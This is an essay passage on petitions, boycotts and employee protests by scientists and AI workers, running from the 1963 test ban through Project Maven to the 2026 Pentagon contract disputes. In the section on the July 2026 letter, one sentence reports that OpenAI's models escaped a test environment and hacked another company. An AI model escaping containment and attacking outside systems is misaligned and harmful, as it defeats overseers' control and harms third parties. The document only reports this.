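Pauling's signers had asked for an end to all tests, but the 1963 treaty allowed them to continue underground. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty stopped the explosions that spread the most fallout, though, and fallout had been the signers' main complaint. Pauling received the Nobel Peace Prize, and Gunnar Jahn, who presented it, asked whether anyone believed that the governments would have reached a treaty by then if no scientist had kept warning the public and the authorities.

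The United States and the Soviet Union might have agreed to the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 without the scientists' public appeals. In 1954, an American test showered a Japanese fishing boat with fallout, which killed one of the crew. Within weeks of the test, Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, called for a halt to testing. Adlai Stevenson campaigned on the issue for the US presidency in 1956. Eisenhower's own science advisers, who had access to the secret data, told him in 1958 that a ban would be to America's advantage. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Kennedy and Khrushchev both badly wanted an agreement. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections.

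Pauling's petition probably helped keep the public worried about fallout, and so made the Partial Test Ban Treaty easier to sign and ratify. The petition can't explain why the treaty came in 1963 or why it took the form it did. The treaty also removed people's greatest fear, fallout, and public pressure for a complete test ban then faded.

### Five thousand scientists on chemical and biological weapons

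From 1961, American forces in Vietnam sprayed herbicides to strip forests and kill crops. They also used tear gas. In January 1966, a group of 29 scientists called the use of chemical and biological weapons immoral and contrary to the national interest, in a petition reported by The Harvard Crimson. The group included Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had spent the summer of 1963 working for the government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

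Meselson then organised a larger appeal. He told a colleague in a letter that summer that he planned to collect most of the signatures through the Federation of American Scientists, which had grown out of the 1945 campaign, and perhaps to ask for a meeting at the White House.

A petition to President Lyndon Johnson warned that chemical and biological weapons could become much cheaper than nuclear ones, putting mass killing within reach of many more countries. A general reluctance to use these weapons held countries back. The signers thought that using any of them, even tear gas, would weaken this reluctance, because nobody could maintain a lasting distinction between weapons that disable people and weapons that kill.

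The signers of the 1967 petition on chemical and biological weapons included seventeen Nobel laureates, according to their press release, *U.S. Scientists Ask Review of Chemical and Biological Weapons Policy* (1967). Kramer reported in *Over 5000 Scientists Ask President To Ban Chemical-Biological Warfare* that Meselson and three other scientists delivered the petition on 14 February 1967 and talked for an hour and a half with Donald Hornig, Johnson's science adviser, and Adrian Fisher, ACDA's deputy director. Truman's officials had never given the signers of Szilard's petition a comparable meeting.

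Over the next eight years, two later presidents did most of what the petitioners had asked.

| What the scientists asked in 1967 | What the government did | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A White House study of policy on these weapons | Nixon ordered one in May 1969 | Yes |
| An end to anti-personnel and anti-crop chemical weapons in Vietnam | Crop spraying stopped in January 1971; Nixon's 1969 policy exempted tear gas | Partly |
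| A promise not to use chemical weapons first | Nixon promised this in November 1969 for lethal and incapacitating agents; Ford added herbicides and riot agents in April 1975, with exceptions | Mostly |
| A promise not to use biological weapons first | Nixon gave them up entirely and ordered the stocks destroyed | Yes, and more |
| Joining the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans using both kinds of weapon in war (in the covering letter) | Nixon sent it to the Senate in 1970; Ford ratified it in 1975 | Yes |

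Ford's exceptions were fairly narrow. American forces could still use herbicides to clear vegetation on their own bases and around the perimeters. They could also use riot control agents defensively to save lives, for example in a rescue or against rioting prisoners.

On paper this is a remarkable success. The official records make it look less simple.

### What Johnson's advisers did with the petition

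Hornig, a chemist who had worked at Los Alamos, had told Johnson in an earlier memo, *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, that several thousand scientists were about to petition him. He suggested that a low-key promise not to use biological weapons first, made beforehand, would let the White House handle them with "the least fuss and controversy".

On the day the petition arrived, Hornig wrote again, in *Scientists' Petition on Chemical and Biological Weapons* (1967). He told Johnson that the group had clearly given the problem "a great deal of responsible thought" and wasn't simply using it to attack the war. He proposed that Johnson announce at a press conference that the United States would not use chemical or biological weapons first, except for riot gases and herbicides. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had agreed with Hornig's earlier proposal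 but didn't want to press the Joint Chiefs of Staff on it without an urgent reason.

Hornig's memo gave Johnson two options to mark, and he marked neither. Another memo to the President, the White House's *Scientists' Petition on Chemical and Biological Weapons*, explained that the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep first use open until they knew more about how well incapacitating agents worked. Johnson left office two years later without promising no first use. Herbicide spraying in Vietnam continued, and nearly 80 per cent of all the herbicide used there was sprayed from 1966 to 1969.

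The petition reached and impressed the right people, but it failed under the president it was addressed to. It may still have helped officials who already wanted the same thing. Fisher's agency, ACDA, had argued in its own paper that American actions might encourage other countries to acquire these weapons. Hornig could point to five thousand signatures when he raised his idea a second time. The policy Nixon announced in 1969 looks much more like Hornig's draft than the petition, because it exempted tear gas and herbicides, as the draft had.

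### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

Other events also preceded the 1969 change of policy. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an Army proving ground in Utah after a nerve agent test. Members of Congress began asking what the Army was doing with such weapons, and Nixon's defence secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for a review. The Joint Chiefs, the Pentagon's analysts, the State Department and the President's science advisers sent in papers.

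Many of these officials thought biological weapons were of little military use. Germs take days to make anyone ill, their effect depends on the weather, and they might spread to the wrong people. The United States could already deter a germ attack with nuclear weapons. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled Nixon reasoning that America would never use germs, so they were no good as a deterrent. Even the Chiefs' objection in 1967 was about what incapacitating agents might turn out to do, and no war plan depended on the weapons they were defending.

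The biggest difference from 1950 is that the twelve physicists had asked for a promise about a weapon the government relied on to defend Europe, while the five thousand asked for one about weapons that many officials didn't expect to miss. Nixon, who was under attack over Vietnam, could make that promise while giving up little, and it would make him look like a peacemaker. He also went further than they had asked, so he very likely had reasons of his own.

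Meselson himself is more likely to have influenced the policy than his petition. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, had been a colleague at Harvard, and Meselson could send him papers while the review was under way. Nixon's announcement left out toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. He extended the ban to them on 14 February 1970, three years to the day after the petition arrived. The introduction to Statecraft's interview with Meselson, *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, credits him alone with that decision. That overstates his role, since members of Congress had also complained about the omission, but a scientist may well settle a question like this one by explaining to the right official why a toxin should be treated like the germs that make it.

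### How the spraying stopped

*From Charles and Francis Darwin to Richard Nixon* (2017) is Meselson's account of the herbicides. He took part in the events, but he gives the dates, names the documents, and claims little credit for himself.

In the autumn of 1969 Meselson obtained an advance copy of a study commissioned by the National Cancer Institute. It found that 2,4,5-T, one of the two ingredients of the herbicide Agent Orange, caused deaths and deformities in the young of mice and rats. Saigon newspapers were already blaming herbicides for birth defects. Meselson and two colleagues took the study to Lee DuBridge, who had opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and was now Nixon's science adviser. While Meselson was still in the room, DuBridge telephoned David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, and the two men agreed to restrict the chemical. DuBridge announced the restriction the same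 day, 29 October.

A few days later DuBridge told Meselson that, according to the manufacturer Dow, the likely cause of the deformities was dioxin, an extremely poisonous impurity. The sample in the study had contained 27 parts per million of it. The government ordered new tests with a purer product containing about one part per million, and mice still had deformed young. In April 1970 Packard cancelled all use of Agent Orange. By the end of May almost all defoliation had ceased.

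The 1967 petition had little to do with the end of the spraying. Its signers had asked President Johnson to stop spraying crops, which covered only about a tenth of the sprayed area. The rest was mostly forest, which the request did not mention, and forest spraying stopped first. Meselson thinks the study would soon have reached the White House without him. He and his colleagues probably made the response faster, and perhaps stronger, because they could explain the findings to a physicist who trusted them.

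Crop destruction was harder to stop because Laird and the Joint Chiefs strongly supported it. The government had good evidence against it for years. A 1967 study based on some 2,400 interviews with Vietnamese found that the enemy still had food while peasants went hungry. The next year, a review for Ellsworth Bunker, the American ambassador in Saigon, estimated that civilians had grown 90 per cent of the crops destroyed in 1967. The spraying continued for more than two years after the review.

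In August 1970 Meselson and John Constable, a doctor, visited Vietnam for the American Association for the Advancement of Science. A military helicopter took them over a valley that US Air Force planes had sprayed a few days earlier. An officer who had helped to plan the spraying told them it was an enemy farming area. He said that the valley had more fields than its few inhabitants could need, that many had been added recently, and that some were hillside terraces, which the local highland people didn't build.

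The two men took sharp photographs. Back home they compared the photographs with Air Force pictures of the same valley from 1965 and with the Army's handbook on the highland tribes. Every one of the officer's signs was wrong or misread, and the photographs showed many small houses throughout the valley. On 12 November they sent their findings to Bunker, to General Creighton Abrams, the American commander, and to the secretary of state, William Rogers.

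That month Bunker and Abrams began a review, and on 9 December 1970 they told Washington that they had decided to phase out crop destruction. Their telegram leaked to the press. On 26 December, the day Meselson and Constable reported to a scientific meeting in Chicago, the White House announced a rapid end to herbicide operations. The last crop mission flew on 7 January 1971.

The timing suggests that the photographs mattered, though the review may have begun before the letter reached Saigon. Meselson also briefed Kissinger, but in mid-December, too late to affect the telegram. The photographs added to the earlier studies evidence from a particular valley, which the military had picked and one of its own officers had described, and where anyone could check the claims. Officials apparently found this harder to disregard than a statistic about 90 per cent of the crops.

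Some of the scientific work came too late to affect any of these decisions. In 1970 standard methods could find dioxin in food only above ten parts per billion, which was more than ten times the dose lethal to guinea pigs. Meselson and his colleague Robert Baughman spent two years developing a test about 10,000 times more sensitive, according to *Advice and Dissent*, by Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel (1974). The test detected dioxin in frozen fish from South Vietnam after the spraying had ended.

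The last items on the petitioners' list, tear gas and herbicides, depended on the Senate. Nixon wanted it to approve the Geneva Protocol on the understanding that the treaty did not cover them, but the Foreign Relations Committee would not agree. The power to withhold approval gave the senators leverage that the five thousand scientists never had. In the State Department's *The Geneva Protocol* (February 1971), Rogers urged Nixon to stop all use of herbicides in Vietnam at once, because he thought this would win the senators over. The deadlock lasted until Ford's administration offered to give up most first use of both as a matter of policy. The Senate then consented, and Ford issued his order of April 1975.

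### The AI employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. Because they believed competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" needed to deliberately pace automated AI development.

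The signers asked for a way to slow AI development, but did not say that anyone should use it yet. Press reports often missed this distinction. Gold's CNN story (2026), *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, began by saying that the signers had urged the government to slow development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the letter's wording because people could sign it whether or not they thought the time to slow down had come. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, thought the letter played down the danger. He wrote that officials would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed this much about whether it would collapse.

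Szilard made a similar compromise in 1945, when he softened his text to win over the chemists. The AI letter's mild wording attracted signers he could not have hoped for, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In an early count that Mowshowitz quotes, there were 546 names from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, or about 4 per cent of those companies' staff. The total had reached 1,324 when Willison wrote about the letter.

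OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the letter. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, and that Meta declined to comment. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like the companies to begin designing these mechanisms before the government got involved.

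The government's response has been thin:

- In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).
- In September, after lawmakers and some AI chief executives had called for a coordinated slowdown, President Trump said that the only regulation AI needed was a "strong and smart president", as Hindustan Times reported in *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*.
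- On 29 September six technology executives signed a White House accord promising internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards. Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* describes it as voluntary, with no penalties. These are checks on each company's own safeguards, and the accord's four layers include nothing for pacing the whole industry. "They're going to police themselves," Trump said, in Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

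The letter asked for an international effort, so talks with China matter most. In September, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to take up the signers' idea. That month Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed a way for their governments to alert each other to serious AI incidents. The alert system was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Bessent also hoped to share methods for testing advanced systems.

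On 19 November Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* mentions a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Bessent said the next day that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement could be important, but the letter's signers hadn't asked for it.

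By early December, the United States had made no public commitment to build the tools. The incident alerts and shared tests come closest, but they have other likely causes. A week before the letter appeared, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. Fortune (2026) reported that officials had also delayed new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before the letter appeared. Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had been pressing Trump for more oversight since at least May. If the government eventually builds something like the tools in the letter, memos like Hornig's would be much better evidence of the signers' influence than the timing.

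## Whether withdrawing labour limits what a government can do

Officials can ignore a petition, but they can't run a research programme without researchers. Scientists who jointly refuse to work should therefore have more power than those who only sign a petition. How much more depends on how easily the government can get the same work from someone else. American physicists tested this in the 1980s, and Google's employees have tested it twice since.

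### The missile defence pledge

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to build a shield that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon became known as Star Wars. In 1985 its officials began offering grants to universities. James Ionson, who ran the grants, said that academics would add prestige to the programme and "influence the Congress to be more generous", according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*. The president of MIT objected that nobody should treat a grant to one of its professors as the university's endorsement of it.

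That summer, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois started a boycott. In the pledge, as printed by the American Physical Society, signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They thought the programme was dangerous and scientifically dubious, and hoped their refusal would persuade the public and Congress to stop supporting it.

By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed. The organisers said the signatories included 57 per cent of the faculty at the country's top twenty physics departments. The total eventually reached about 7,200.

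Officials replied that enough other people wanted the money. In the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*, Ionson said the pledge would have no impact whatsoever, because most signers worked in fields unrelated to missile defence. A spokesman added that universities had sent in 3,000 proposals in the first months of 1986, and that the office could fund only a tenth of them. The office could therefore have lost about 2,700 proposals before it ran short of projects. The officials had an interest in playing down the pledge, and they didn't say how good the proposals were. But Lisbeth Gronlund, one of the organisers, conceded that "there are lots of people still willing to work on it".

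The pledge also did not reach most of the people whose work the programme needed. An SDI official said that very little of the programme's research was basic research, the kind universities do. Much of the rest took place in government laboratories and defence companies, whose staff had little control over where their funding came from. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* pointed out that, for some of them, taking the pledge might have amounted to promising to resign. A group of these scientists instead wrote to Congress, asking it to keep SDI small enough to count as exploratory research.

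So the boycott was strongest where refusing was cheapest. A professor who had never applied for an SDI grant gave up only the chance of one. (Signing wasn't entirely safe, though. A senior Pentagon official had told the Senate that he didn't much want to fund outspoken opponents of the department's aims, even for basic research.)

The organisers were also trying to influence Congress. John Kogut of Illinois told The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's `star wars'* that if they could slow SDI's growth, Congress would have time to reassess it. Physics Today's *SDI* compared what the administration requested with what Congress approved:

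| Fiscal year | Requested ($ billion) | Approved ($ billion) | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 2.00 | 1.62 | 19% |
| 1986 | 4.01 | 3.11 | 22% |
| 1987 | 5.41 | 3.53 | 35% |

The programme's budget more than doubled in two years, so the boycott didn't stop it from growing. But growth slowed from 92 per cent in 1986 to 14 per cent in 1987, and Congress settled the 1987 figure five months after the organisers announced their results, so the boycott may have contributed to the slowdown.

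Congress had already cut the SDI request by a fifth for 1985, before the pledge existed. In June 1986 members of a Senate committee attributed the latest cut to a shortage of government money and lawmakers' growing doubts that the shield would work (Los Angeles Times, 1986). The boycott may well have added to those doubts, but so did several critical technical reports. In May, 49 senators had complained that spending on SDI was growing faster than the technology was improving. They were asking for a slower programme, which most physicists also seem to have wanted. In a random survey of 549 physicists, commissioned by a group opposed to SDI, 62 per cent were against deploying a system, but 77 per cent supported basic laboratory research.

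The Senate first voted against SDI in September 1989, when it refused by 66 to 34 to add $300 million. By then relations with the Soviet Union had improved, and Congress wanted money for other things. President Clinton cancelled the programme in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Gronlund (2023), in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*, writes that expert opposition left SDI "politically wounded". That is plausible, but she was one of the experts, and the end of the Cold War is an obvious alternative explanation.

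The best evidence that the boycott had some effect comes from General James Abrahamson, who directed SDI. In the autumn of 1986 he admitted that the campaign was having a lot of impact, and said he would very much have liked many of the signers to be in favour of the programme. His office could replace their labour, but it couldn't easily find another group of physicists whose approval would matter as much to Congress.

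### Project Maven

In March 2018 journalists revealed that Google was already helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Fortune (2018) reported that staff petitioned Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the work and publish a policy that neither Google nor its contractors "will ever build warfare technology". They also warned that Maven would damage Google's "ability to compete for talent", according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project*. This was a shrewd argument, because managers were trying to hire the same sort of people who were signing the petition.

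More than 4,000 employees signed, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would not renew the contract. Work continued until March 2019, when the eighteen-month contract expired.

Accounts differ on what else Google promised. Bloomberg's *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018) quotes a celebratory email in which the organisers told the petition's signers that Google would not pursue similar contracts. Several people told The Intercept (2018) that the company had made no commitment to turn down other military work on AI. Google soon published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, but it removed that promise in 2025.

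The staff won the main thing they had asked of Google, but the Pentagon still got AI software to analyse its drone footage. Other contractors, most prominently the data-analysis company Palantir, continued the work on Maven, and the military later expanded it. The protest fully succeeded for employees who had refused on grounds of conscience to do the work themselves, but it only made the Pentagon change suppliers and did not keep AI out of drone warfare.

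Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, examined the Maven campaign and similar ones in *Activism by the AI Community* (2020). He attributed the campaigns' success to AI researchers' shared culture and to their bargaining power, which came from being few in number and in high demand. He was unsure whether either would last.

### Two companies and one customer

In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline to drop its **red lines**, the uses a company says it will not permit under any contract. Anthropic's red lines were mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI, whose employees feared that their companies would accept the terms Anthropic had refused.

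Some Google and OpenAI employees published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked the leaders of both companies to "put aside their differences and stand together" in refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for those two purposes (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*). The letter had more than 200 signers on 27 February and nearly 900 by 10 March, according to Fortune (2026).

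The signers argued that the Pentagon was dividing the companies by making each afraid that the others would give in. They wrote that this could work only while none of the companies knew where the others stood. A small game with numbers can show when this argument is correct and when it is wrong.

Suppose two companies make radars that see through walls. Both insist that the police get a warrant before using one, and the interior minister wants them to drop the requirement. Each company can hold (keep the requirement) or yield (drop it). Its score for each outcome combines everything it cares about, including profit, reputation and keeping its engineers.

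If both hold, the minister has to accept warrants, and each company scores 4. If both yield, they share the contract but lose some engineers and goodwill, and each scores 2. If only one holds, it loses the business and scores 0. The company that yields gets the whole contract and all of the blame, so its score depends on which matters more.

| Your company | The other company | Your score if the blame outweighs the extra business | Your score if the extra business outweighs the blame |
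|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Holds | 4 | 4 |
| Yields | Holds | 3 | 5 |
| Holds | Yields | 0 | 0 |
| Yields | Yields | 2 | 2 |

When the blame outweighs the business, the companies are in what economists call an assurance game. Holding is better for you if the other company holds (4 against 3), but yielding is better if it yields (2 against 0). If you think it will hold with probability *p*, holding gives you 4*p* on average and yielding gives you 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. Two companies that both want to keep the warrants could therefore both give them up because each was only 60 per cent sure that the other would hold. In this case the letter's signers are right, and reliable information would solve the problem.

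When the extra business outweighs the blame, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If the other company holds, you get 5 by yielding and 4 by holding. If it yields, you get 2 by yielding and 0 by holding. Whatever the other company does, you do better by yielding, so finding out its plans doesn't help. Both companies yield and score 2, although each would score 4 if both held.

Employees can change this second game by leaving companies that yield. If enough engineers would leave that a yielding company loses more than 1 point, yielding while the other holds scores less than 4, and the dilemma becomes an assurance game. If a yielding company would lose 2 points, holding is at least as good as yielding whatever the other company does. The government can counter this by penalising companies that hold, and a penalty of more than 1 point on each turns the assurance game back into a dilemma.

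The letter mostly supplied information. Google's managers could learn from it that many OpenAI employees wanted to keep the limits, but not whether OpenAI's managers would keep them. A promise to leave if their companies yielded would have changed the scores, but the signers didn't make one.

The events of that week suggest that information wasn't enough. On Thursday 26 February Anthropic said publicly that it would keep its red lines. On Friday OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, knowing that its main rival had held firm. In an assurance game between the two companies, that knowledge should have been enough for OpenAI to hold firm too.

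OpenAI could answer that it hadn't yielded, because it said its contract protected the same red lines, though critics found wide loopholes. It also had more than one rival. Elon Musk's company xAI was willing to accept the Pentagon's terms, and the government may need only one willing supplier. Suppose a company has two rivals that decide independently and are equally likely to hold out, and either can spoil the effort by yielding. Holding out is then worthwhile for the company only if each rival is at least about 82 per cent likely to hold out too. With six rivals, the figure is 93 per cent.

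Protest had some effect at OpenAI afterwards. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led its work on hardware and robotics, left over the deal, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for a deal that looked "opportunistic and sloppy". OpenAI kept the contract but, according to TechRadar's *‘Human lives are already being lost’*, then amended it to rule out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys.

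### Google signs

By April, OpenAI and xAI had both agreed to let the military use their models for any lawful purpose on classified networks, and Google was close to doing the same with its model, Gemini. In both versions of the radar game, a company whose rival has already yielded gets 2 if it yields too and 0 if it holds. Google's employees could no longer hope to reassure their managers about the competition, so they needed to make signing hurt the company.

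On Monday 27 April, more than 560 Google employees sent chief executive Sundar Pichai a letter asking him to refuse all classified work. They argued that on a classified network, harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them" (*Google staff urge chief executive to block US military AI use*, The Irish Times). About two-fifths of the signers worked in Google's AI division, and a similar share worked in its cloud business. More than 18 were senior staff, including directors and vice-presidents. About a third stayed anonymous.

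News that Google had signed broke the same day. Its contract states that Gemini "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Experts cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) said this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer who studies AI policy, added that Google must remove technical safeguards if they stop the government from doing something lawful. He thought OpenAI's contract gave more protection, although OpenAI had published only part of it.

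Google told its staff that it worked "proudly" with the military. The letter had about a thousand signatures by early May, but the company didn't back down. It could point out that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms. Listening to its staff in 2018 had put one contract at risk, but in 2026 Google risked being treated like Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk and ordered its contractors to stop using. Such a penalty turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, because a company then does better by accepting the terms even if the others refuse.

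### Turner's plan

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, spent two months trying to prevent the deal and left after Google signed it. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes in unusual detail how he tried to work out where employees' power lies.

Turner decided early on that Google wouldn't care if a hundred ordinary engineers quit. But a few people who are very hard to replace do much of the most important work in AI, so he thought ten of them quitting might be enough, or even one. He settled on Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, who had signed a pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons and had publicly criticised mass surveillance. Turner hoped Dean would tell Pichai he couldn't stay if Google signed.

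Turner gathered about 250 signatures on a private petition to Dean, and found several senior employees who indicated they would back him. He also wrote 25 pages of contract terms, so that Dean would have something specific to demand. The terms included a review body, appointed by the chief scientist, to advise on government contracts. Google could overrule the body, but would have to disclose that it had done so in a yearly report to all its AI staff.

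In March Dean and other employees of Google and OpenAI signed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon. According to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, the brief added to the worries of some officials who were already reluctant to rely on Google because it had abandoned Maven. They feared that Google might sign a deal and then withdraw again. So the 2018 protest was still making the Pentagon cautious in 2026, and the staff's activity that year may have delayed the deal a little.

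When Turner and Dean met for lunch on 17 March, Dean didn't take up Turner's suggestion that Dean head the review body. Turner then sent his proposal to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who asked two senior policy staff to evaluate it, but as far as Turner could tell, they never did.

Turner infers that Dean never threatened to resign, because the final contract contained no binding concessions. This is a reasonable guess, but he won't say what they discussed at lunch, and Dean might have made the threat without Pichai believing it. Turner's belief that Dean could have stopped the deal is harder to assess, since nobody seems to have tried. Even if Google had withdrawn, the Pentagon would still have had OpenAI and xAI. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have refused his terms, but thinks Google, OpenAI and Anthropic might have formed a coalition if Google had shown some independence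 sooner.

Turner has a good reason for relying on one person. If several senior employees agree to resign together, he argues, the company needs to persuade only a few of them to stay, which it can do with large bonuses. The others then start to doubt the group, conclude that leaving would achieve nothing, and stay too. They are in much the same position as the two radar companies, except that their employer can see who is wavering and pay those people to stay.

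Turner knew of only one other person who left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android. About a dozen people had left over Maven.

On 5 August, Google announced that Hassabis would step down as chief executive to become chairman. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that news of the departure of Dean and several other prominent researchers followed minutes later. Turner added a note to his essay welcoming Dean's departure as consistent with the 2018 pledge, though he acknowledged that no public information linked it to the Pentagon. Whatever his reasons, Dean left more than three months after Google had signed. A threat to resign can influence a decision only if it comes with a demand and the decision is still open.

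### Why employees have less leverage now

Belfield attributed the AI community's early successes to a shared culture and scarce skills. The campaign of 2026 offers some evidence about which mattered more. One of its organisers claimed almost total consensus within DeepMind against the Pentagon work. The organiser had an interest in saying so, and far fewer people signed than in 2018. But a message in which Turner criticised the Pentagon's terms drew more than 125 hearts from colleagues, so there was plenty of agreement. Google still signed with the Pentagon, which suggests that the shared culture had never been enough without the bargaining power that scarce skills provided.

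That power has weakened. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned from Google over Maven, pointed to layoffs across the industry and companies' hopes that AI will replace engineers. She also said that after Maven, Google shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues hadn't heard of the contract because the company never announced it to them.

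Google has also become more willing to punish protest. In April 2024 it dismissed dozens of employees after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. A union could give employees some protection and let them bargain as a group. About 300 DeepMind staff in London were reportedly trying to join the Communication Workers Union in the spring of 2025, partly because of the company's military ties. Google still signed a year later.

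The work has also changed. According to the petitioners of 2018, Google's engineers were building a customised surveillance system for Maven. If they had stopped work, it would have stayed unfinished. In 2026 the Pentagon was buying access to a general-purpose model that Google had already built. If every signer of the April letter had resigned, the military could still have used Gemini. Losing them would have hurt later versions, perhaps badly, but an official who wants a model this year may not worry much about that.

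AI is also taking over some of the research, and *Pacing the Frontier* says companies may soon automate all of it. If that is right, a strike by researchers will slow a company down less each year, because managers can give more of the strikers' work to the models. For a while, automation could make the few people who direct the research even more valuable, as Turner assumed when he chose Dean. But those people are often executives with large shareholdings and close ties to the colleagues they would have to defy.

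A company is harder to replace than its employees are. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, it withheld its model as well as its labour. Employees may therefore have more influence if they persuade their company to commit to limits on how its work is used before a government asks for it than if they threaten to leave afterwards. Employees who expect that AI will soon do much of their work have another reason to try this early, while their employer still needs them.

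## Whether limits on use hold once they are written down

In June 2018, within a week of telling its staff that it would not renew Project Maven, Google published its AI Principles. They ended with a list of applications the company would not pursue, including weapons or other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate ...", and technologies for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Sundar Pichai wrote that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

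Both promises gave Google wide latitude. The principal purpose of software that sorts drone footage is sorting, even if an officer uses the results to pick a target. Governments have also never agreed on which norms of surveillance are internationally accepted. Google judged its own compliance, but the list was public, so staff and reporters could compare any new contract with it.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained on the company's blog that AI had become a general-purpose technology and that countries were competing to lead in it. They wrote that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security". In its new principles, Google promises appropriate human oversight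 and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but it doesn't name any application it will refuse.

The point about general-purpose technology has some force, because a model that can write poems or plan an air raid has no principal purpose. Competition between countries is a reason to help democracies defend themselves, but the old principles already allowed much of that, and competition doesn't explain why Google also dropped the promise about surveillance. According to *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Hassabis still insisted after the 2026 Pentagon deal that the principles "haven't changed".

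Google could rewrite its principles without anyone else's consent, but Anthropic had put its limits into an agreement with its customers, which should have made them harder to change.

### Anthropic's two limits

The fullest account of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Those companies accepted a usage policy looser than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 the policy allowed the military to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans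 and lethal autonomous warfare.

These limits didn't seem to trouble the Pentagon at first. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two. In a memorandum on 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy, ordering officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the memorandum, points out that it also treated the Pentagon's own testing and evaluation as obstacles, which a new Barrier Removal Board could waive.

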